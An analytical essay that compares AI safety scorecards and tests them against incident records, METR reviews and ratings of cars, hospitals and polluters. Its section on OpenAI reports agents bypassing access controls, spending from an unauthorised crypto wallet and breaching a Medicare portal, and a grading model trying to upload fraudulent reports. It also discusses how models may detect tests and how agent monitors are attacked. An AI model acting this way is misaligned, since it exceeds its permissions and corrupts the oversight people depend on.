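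Some categories measured very little. One reader of the 2024 version thought its security scores ranked the companies in the wrong order, because large technology companies have been protecting valuable systems for much longer than Anthropic or OpenAI have. Stein-Perlman also had the impression that Google's security was better, but he couldn't find objective criteria that would show this from public information. Google DeepMind ranked first for security in the 2025 version, with a score of 5%.

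In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mainly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the numbers were so prominent, he answered that they were much better than nothing or any existing substitute. Another reader asked what a score of 37% or 50% meant. Such a score doesn't mean that the company has removed that share of the risk.

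In September 2025 Stein-Perlman posted a notice, without giving a reason, that he was no longer maintaining the site and might return to it or hand it to someone else. At the launch he had said that the project was originally meant to attract attention but wasn't on track to do so, and had asked for help finding an institution to house it.

### How closely the rankings match

Each cell below gives a company's rank among the five, with its score in brackets.

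| Company | SaferAI | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Transparency index, 2025 | AI Lab Watch, simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (34%) | 1 (2.67) | 1 (46) | 1 (26.3%) |
| OpenAI | 2 (33%) | 2 (2.31) | 3 (35) | 3 (16.1%) |
| Google DeepMind | 4 (20%) | 3 (2.08) | 2 (41) | 2 (19.6%) |
| Meta | 3 (21%) | 5 (1.10) | 4 (31) | 5 (4.7%) |
| xAI | 5 (16%) | 4 (1.17) | 5 (14) | 4 (5.3%) |

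The Spearman correlation, which Ren and colleagues used to compare rankings of models, also works for rankings of companies. SaferAI and the AI Safety Index give Anthropic and OpenAI the same ranks, differ by one place on Google DeepMind and xAI, and differ by two on Meta. The squares of these differences add up to 6. With five companies, the correlation is

1 − (6 × 6) ÷ (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.70.

A random ranking of the five companies would match SaferAI's order at least this well about 12% of the time, because 14 of the 120 possible orders do.

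Correlations for the other pairs range from 0.50 (SaferAI and AI Lab Watch) to 0.90 (AI Lab Watch with either the AI Safety Index or the transparency index). The transparency index correlates at 0.70 with SaferAI and 0.80 with the AI Safety Index.

These figures can also change a lot when two neighbouring companies swap places. In the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, Meta and xAI swapped places and the other three kept their order. That alone raises the correlation with SaferAI's ranking from an unremarkable 0.70 to 0.90, which many researchers would call statistically significant because random orders would reach it only about 4% of the time.

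All four scorecards put Anthropic first among the five companies, and all four put OpenAI and Google DeepMind above xAI. They split two against two on whether Meta is ahead of xAI, and also on whether OpenAI is ahead of Google DeepMind, so they would not give a clear answer to a funder choosing between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Why some of the agreement is built in

The scorecards aren't independent of one another. The Future of Life Institute grades safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and four headings. For its indicator on technical safety research, it draws on Stein-Perlman's tracker of what companies have published.

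The borrowed indicators don't seem to explain much of the agreement, however. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each for their frameworks, and Meta and xAI a D+ each. If we drop the frameworks domain and average the other five letter grades, Meta and xAI tie for last and the other three stay in order. The correlation with SaferAI rises slightly, to 0.82.

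The overall rankings also partly hide a disagreement about the frameworks. The Institute's reviewers graded Google DeepMind's framework a full letter above Meta's, while SaferAI scored Meta's one percentage point above Google DeepMind's. Comparing the framework results is a fairer test of agreement than comparing totals, because both groups judged the same kind of document under the same headings. Perhaps the Institute's reviewers let their general opinion of each company influence the grade. They might also have cared about different parts of the text, since they could weight the four indicators however they liked.

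Shared documents are probably a bigger source of agreement than shared indicators. Everyone who rates these companies reads the same safety frameworks, model cards and research papers. Suppose two scorecards each correlate at 0.8 with the amount a company publishes and have nothing else in common. They will correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other, even if publishing more has no connection with safety.

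A better test would compare a scorecard with evidence from a different source. For example, researchers could anonymously survey safety staff at each company about how often managers had overruled their objections to a release, then check whether this happened least often at the best-rated companies. If it did, document-writing would be a much less plausible explanation.

### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

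In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad set of tests and its work with various outside testers. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, had done things nobody authorised. Most of the cases dated from May or June.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes several of these incidents. After a government website blocked its request for data, one internal model bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of figures on hospital beds, although the question of whether this was ethical had come up repeatedly in its written reasoning. In another case, a model came across a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and made a payment from it, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In October,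 a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

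OpenAI got the best marks for assessing risk after two months of missing serious misbehaviour by its own models, which looks bad for the grade. But the reviewers could hardly have known, because they worked from evidence gathered up to 3 June, and OpenAI itself learned of many of the incidents months after they happened. OpenAI's lead was also small, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind also got a C+ in that domain. And the domain covers whether a company looks for dangers rather than how its models behave.

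The Institute's written advice was more useful than the C+ it gave OpenAI. In its July report, the Institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using a model internally before many employees had access to it. A reader could have guessed from this advice, but not from the grade, that internal use was a weak spot at OpenAI. The hospital-bed case involved an internal model, and in response to that and other incidents OpenAI stopped its models from reaching the live internet during training and evaluation.

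### Heavy use and candour

A count of published incidents depends on four things:

published incidents = agent tasks × incidents per task × share noticed × share published.

A scorecard should predict only the second of these, the rate per task. The following invented example shows how badly the count can mislead.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 1 billion | 100 million |
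| Incidents per 10 million tasks | 1 | 5 |
| Incidents that happen | 100 | 50 |
| Share the company notices | 50% | 10% |
| Share of those it publishes | 40% | 20% |
| Published incidents | 20 | 1 |

Company A appears to have twenty times as many incidents as company B, although its agents misbehave only a fifth as often.

OpenAI has recently become more like company A in how much it looks for incidents and publishes them. It set up its disclosure page after the Hugging Face hack in July. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) described September's batch as the first under a new disclosure framework. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems. It has since extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to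 all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic. If the published count goes up next year, better detection may be the reason.

A recent fall in incidents is not yet evidence of improvement, because OpenAI can take months to find them. The cryptocurrency payment happened on 26 June and OpenAI found it in September, at least 67 days later. With the same delay, OpenAI would not have found an incident from 20 August until at least 26 October, ten days after Forlini's article. Incidents may appear concentrated in May and June partly because OpenAI had more time to find them.

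Such disclosures are hard to score. The AI Safety Index counts reporting serious incidents under information sharing and responding to them under current harms. The same announcement could raise one grade and lower the other, and each reviewer has to decide which effect is larger.

Nobody seems to have published incident figures for several companies that correct for how much each company's models are used or how candidly it reports. The closest thing to a denominator comes from Anthropic, which has the highest overall grade. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August the company's disclosure that its filters for dangerous biology had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Even if the filters had stayed off until the day the article appeared, more than eight of those months would have fallen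 before the Institute stopped gathering evidence.

The 133 million exchanges were opportunities for harm, so we can't tell from them how many people tried to get weapons advice or whether anyone succeeded. We also can't conclude that Anthropic is more careless than a company that has disclosed nothing comparable. But a safeguard was missing for most of a year at the company that every scorecard ranks first among the five.

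Outsiders could plant incidents at a company to estimate what share it notices. Suppose testers stage 50 pieces of misbehaviour and the company's monitors catch 30, or 60%. If real misbehaviour is about as hard to spot, 19 real cases found would imply that about 32 happened. Dividing that estimate by the number of agent tasks would give a rate that could be compared with the company's grade. The data for such an estimate may already exist, because METR, an independent evaluator, has attacked the internal agent-monitoring systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic to test them.

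### What METR found inside Anthropic

Outside reviewers can also check a scorecard if they are given access to unpublished material. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. METR warned at the time that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

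METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of judging such things. Much of the other evidence listed in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* was also internal, including tests of AI research ability and monitoring for signs that progress was speeding up.

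The question in that dispute is how much AI already speeds up the making of better AI, which could leave less time to notice and fix dangers. In July METR (2026) tried to answer part of it from outside, using a standard economic formula. If researchers spent a share β of their time writing code before AI arrived, and now produce M times as much code, their overall output rises by a factor of M^β. With half their time spent on coding and eight times as much code, that gives

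8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

Allowing for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code brought the figure down to between 2.3 and 2.7. Other problems were harder to fix from outside, such as the possibility that AI writes longer code to do the same job. If only half of the eightfold increase were useful, the figure would be 4^0.5 = 2. METR noted that Anthropic's internal data could settle at least some of these problems.

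METR then got access to such data, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal figures on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

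The estimate remains uncertain even with that much access. On the main benchmark index, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

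The gap of 0.03 matters because one of Anthropic's tests for a highly capable model is a doubling plausibly due to automated research. The public wording put the company below a doubling, while the private wording left open whether it had reached one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration and that the models it covered had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic, however, that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

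A scorecard based on public documents could not have caught this, because its raters had no way to learn that Anthropic's private estimate was so close to the threshold. They would have seen a long risk report with a clear statement about the threshold, and would probably have given Anthropic credit for both. They could have noticed that the threshold had changed, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists that change in its introduction.

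METR's review doesn't justify ranking Anthropic lower, because METR examined only one company. Another might understate its progress by more, or publish no estimate that anyone could check. To correct a ranking, reviewers would need similar access to every company on it. METR's work at Anthropic covered only one kind of risk and took about 28 person-weeks. Reviewing all nine companies in the AI Safety Index the same way would take nearly five person-years per edition.

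### Who controls what the reviewers publish

Readers outside Anthropic still can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable reason, since a detailed account of how one company speeds up its research could help others do the same. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing text was dangerous to publish rather than only commercially valuable.

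Under the terms METR had negotiated, it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, say whether its findings depended on them, and state its main conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. This requires a lot of trust, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

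METR had published a review on weaker terms two weeks earlier. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

A company's right to veto outside reviewers' reports can distort the public record even if the company seldom uses it. Suppose reviewers write 20 reports, 12 favourable and 8 critical, and companies block half of the critical ones. The public then sees 12 favourable reports out of 16, or 75%, when the true share is 60%. Anthropic has let METR publish criticism more than once, which is decent evidence that it doesn't block every unwelcome finding.

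Companies also decide whether to let reviewers in, at least until compulsory audits such as those in Illinois begin. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the company's models and needs Anthropic's goodwill to return. METR says it has worked on pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. That list doesn't include xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, the three companies that got an F in July, so METR's inside reviews can't be used to check the lowest grades.

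## Ratings in other fields that were checked against harm

Nobody seems to have compared an AI scorecard with how much harm the rated companies later caused. Researchers have done this for ratings of cars, hospitals and polluters, with mixed results. How well the ratings matched later harm depended largely on how often the harm happens, whether the rater tests the product itself, whether the people being rated can choose which outcomes count, and whether raters agree on what they are trying to predict.

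### Crash tests and driver deaths

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, has tested cars since 2003 by driving a 1,500-kilogram barrier into their sides at 50 km/h. It measures how far the side caves in and uses two dummies to estimate how badly the impact would injure people in the car, then rates the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

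*IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* (2011), by two of the institute's own researchers, Teoh and Lund, checked the ratings against ten years of American crashes. The study took deaths from a federal census of fatal crashes and estimated the number of crashes from a federal sample of police reports. It included only cars with head and torso side airbags as standard equipment, so whether a car had them couldn't explain the results.

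| Rating for driver protection | Drivers killed | Drivers in left-side crashes | Deaths per 100,000 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 150 | 163,657 | 92 |
| Acceptable | 44 | 32,390 | 136 |
| Marginal | 99 | 52,072 | 190 |
| Poor | 64 | 18,433 | 347 |

Drivers of good-rated cars were about 74% less likely to die in such a crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. After adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight, Teoh and Lund found a 70% difference. Good-rated cars also had 75% fewer deaths per registered car. If they had crashed less often, this gap would have been much larger than the gap in deaths per crash.

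One result gives some reason for doubt. Good-rated cars also had 57% fewer deaths per registered car in frontal crashes, which the side test doesn't simulate. For people sitting on the side that was hit, the reduction was 68%. If the whole frontal difference came from something unrelated to the test, such as more careful drivers, the death rate attributable to side protection would be

0.32 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 0.74

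of the rate in poor-rated cars, a reduction of only 26%. Teoh and Lund think instead that a stronger body protects people in every kind of crash. That is plausible, because the rating for the car's structure predicted deaths better than any other part of the test. When they considered all the parts together, it was the only one with a statistically significant effect.

No publisher of an AI scorecard can check its own indicators against harm. SaferAI gives governance a quarter of its marks based on judgement, and it has no record of harm that could show whether governance should count for half the marks or none.

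The large number of crashes made the check possible. The 95% confidence interval for the 74% reduction runs from about 65% to 80%, allowing only for chance variation in the number of deaths. With a tenth as many deaths, or about one year's data, the interval would run from 33% to 90%. Serious AI incidents are much rarer in the public record.

The institute also tests the product itself, whereas most AI scorecards rely heavily on documents. Safety benchmarks are closer to a crash test, but a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better, while a car's steel door bends the same way in a laboratory as on a road.

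Even a good test stops distinguishing between products once nearly all of them pass. Only 17% of the cars tested earned a good side-impact rating when the programme began. *Occurrence of serious injury in real-world side impacts of vehicles with good side-impact protection ratings* (Brumbelow, Mueller and Arbelaez, 2015) puts the figure at 93% for 2012–2014 models, yet side impacts still accounted for about a quarter of deaths among car occupants in 2012. A later analysis that Mueller describes found fewer deaths in cars that did better on the measurements behind the ratings, so a car could become safer without moving up a grade. Publishers of AI scorecards could similarly release the detailed results behind their letter grades.

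### Heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania

In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked heart arteries. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were.

Early studies of New York's report cards, by Hannan and colleagues in 1994 and Peterson and colleagues in 1998, found large improvements in care. Peterson's group estimated that the report cards had cut the death rate within 30 days of surgery by 0.7 percentage points. Other researchers found that badly rated hospitals had changed how they treated patients and that highly rated ones had gained market share, which could plausibly explain the improvements.

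These studies covered only people who had the operation, and surgeons choose whom to operate on. Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients. Eighty are fairly healthy, and 2% of them die. The other twenty are frail in ways the official data don't record, and 10% of them die. On average, 3.6 of the 100 die. If the surgeon turns away ten of the frail patients, the published death rate falls from 3.6% to 2.6 ÷ 90, or 2.9%. But if those ten each have a 15% chance of dying without surgery, average deaths among the original 100 rise to 4.1.

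To avoid this problem, *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) followed elderly people admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Hospitals have little chance to select these patients because a heart attack is an emergency. The study used records of about 1.77 million such cases from 1987 to 1994, and compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards began with the change in other states. For example, if readmissions had risen by three points in the two states and by one point elsewhere, this method would have attributed two points of the rise to the report cards.

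The method works only if the states would otherwise have followed the same trend. As one check, Dranove and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the nearby states of Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, and the harm to sicker patients remained large.

They found strong evidence that surgeons had selected healthier patients. They measured how ill patients had been by what hospitals spent on them in the year before treatment. Between 1990 and 1994, this spending fell by 7.0% among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania, the two states with report cards, compared with 1.6% in three nearby states and almost no change in all other states combined. Among heart-attack patients it rose by between 8% and 10% in every group of states, so the difference didn't come from a healthier population. In a separate survey, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept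 only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

Patients who had already been in hospital during the year before their heart attack did worst. Added together, the published estimates imply that the report cards raised these patients' rate of readmission for heart failure by about 2.1 percentage points, against an average of 9.4% for all heart-attack patients. Readmissions for another heart attack rose by about 0.4 points, against an average of 5.5%. Deaths rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis and showed no clear change in another. Healthier patients had more bypass operations but gained little from them.

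When Dranove and colleagues looked only at surgery patients, as the earlier studies had, they too found that the death rate had fallen, by about one percentage point. They attribute the fall to the choice of healthier patients rather than to better care.

The report cards may still have done good in the longer run, since the data cover at most their first four years, when hospitals had little time to improve their surgeons' skills. More of the sickest patients were already going to teaching hospitals, which was a benefit. A later study by Chen and Meinecke found both patient selection and better care under public report cards, according to Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality report cards* (2012).

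AI companies can influence which outcomes are counted even more easily than surgeons can. If a scorecard covers only released models, a company can improve its score by keeping a risky model for internal use, where it can still cause harm. Dranove and colleagues suggest that report cards might work better if they covered everyone with an illness rather than everyone who had an operation. An AI scorecard could similarly cover every model above a set capability level, released or not, and count incidents that victims report as well as those that companies disclose. This would still miss some incidents, because victims don't always notice them. Australia's government learned that OpenAI had breached the government's health-insurance portal months after it happened.

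### Ratings of corporate conduct

Investors use ESG ratings to compare companies' environmental, social and governance conduct. These ratings resemble AI scorecards more than crash tests do, because they combine many different practices and depend heavily on what companies disclose.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six environmental, social and governance (ESG) raters' scores for the same 924 companies. Correlations between raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. By their calculation, credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99. Credit raters have a fairly clear target, the probability that a borrower will default, while ESG raters each decide for themselves what good conduct means.

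To find out where the disagreement came from, the researchers sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much weight each rater gave to each category. For every pair of raters, they first isolated the effect of categories that only one of the two covered. They then recalculated both ratings with identical weights, so any difference in the shared categories had to come from measurement. They attributed the remaining disagreement to the weights.

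| Source of disagreement | Example | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One rater judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
| Scope | One rater includes lobbying, another leaves it out | 38% |
| Weights | Both include the same subjects, but one gives labour practices more importance | 6% |

Under a different method of splitting the disagreement, scope contributed as much as measurement, and weights still contributed little. Raters disagreed even on facts that anyone can look up. Their scores on whether the same person chairs a company's board and runs the company correlated at only 0.59.

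Berg and colleagues also found that a rater who scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others. This "rater effect" explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers may have graded safety frameworks in the same way.

Like ESG ratings, AI scorecards lack an agreed target. If their disagreements resemble those among ESG raters, agreeing on weights would achieve little, and comparing how they score the same practice at the same company would be more useful. Forcing all raters to use one standard also has a drawback. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this for ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate.

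Agreement among raters wouldn't show that their ratings predict harm. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2007) tested whether the ratings from KLD, one of the six raters, do so, using pollution, fines and spills at 588 American companies. KLD lists environmental "concerns", such as recent fines, and "strengths", such as programmes to prevent pollution.

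Among companies of similar size in the same industry, each additional concern was associated with almost three times the toxic emissions, 69% higher fines two years later, and a rise in the chance of a major spill from 14.0% to 16.6%. Much of this was because heavy polluters tend to remain heavy polluters. But after Chatterji and colleagues accounted for each company's past record, each additional concern still predicted 33% more emissions and 50% higher fines.

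The total number of strengths did not clearly predict any of these outcomes. Of the 32 companies with the highest emissions relative to sales, KLD had flagged only 53% for substantial emissions.

If AI companies are like companies that emit toxic pollution, their past failures would predict future harm better than good marks for their policies. The comparison is hard to make because most of what outsiders know about AI incidents comes from voluntary disclosure, whereas American companies have to report toxic emissions to the government. The incident reports that California now requires could eventually provide a better record.

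There is also some evidence that bad ratings can improve conduct. According to Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Social responsibility: do outside ratings affect companies?*, Chatterji and Toffel found that companies with poor initial KLD ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other companies. Companies often improve after an unusually bad year anyway, so the finding is convincing only if the comparison companies had started with similarly bad records.

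### Where the comparison with AI fails

The crash and hospital studies counted deaths, the harm people most wanted to prevent. No AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers would have to count smaller incidents instead.

Even this would take a long time. Suppose well-rated AI companies have half as many serious incidents per task as badly rated ones, and both groups handle the same number of tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 73 incidents in total. At 12 comparable incidents a year, that would take about six years. The calculation assumes the incidents are independent. If one fault in one company's model caused ten of them, those ten would provide little more evidence than a single incident.

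Six years is far too long for products that change within months. Teoh and Lund could combine ten years of crashes because a car keeps the same structure as long as it is on the road. In 2026, xAI moved from Grok 4.20 to Grok 4.6, and Anthropic published five versions of its safety policy. By the time enough incidents had accumulated, the ratings would describe models and rules that companies had already replaced. Raters could focus on habits that may last longer, such as whether a company finishes its tests before employees start using a model, but a change of leadership can alter those too.

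A rating that predicts common incidents could still miss rare, much worse ones. By 2012, nearly every car earned a good rating in the IIHS's older frontal test, but people were still dying in frontal crashes, so the institute added a harder test. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of cars rated good on the new test are 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. The institute found the old test's weakness from crash deaths and checked the new test against later deaths, but people who design tests for catastrophic AI risks have to find the weaknesses before anyone dies.
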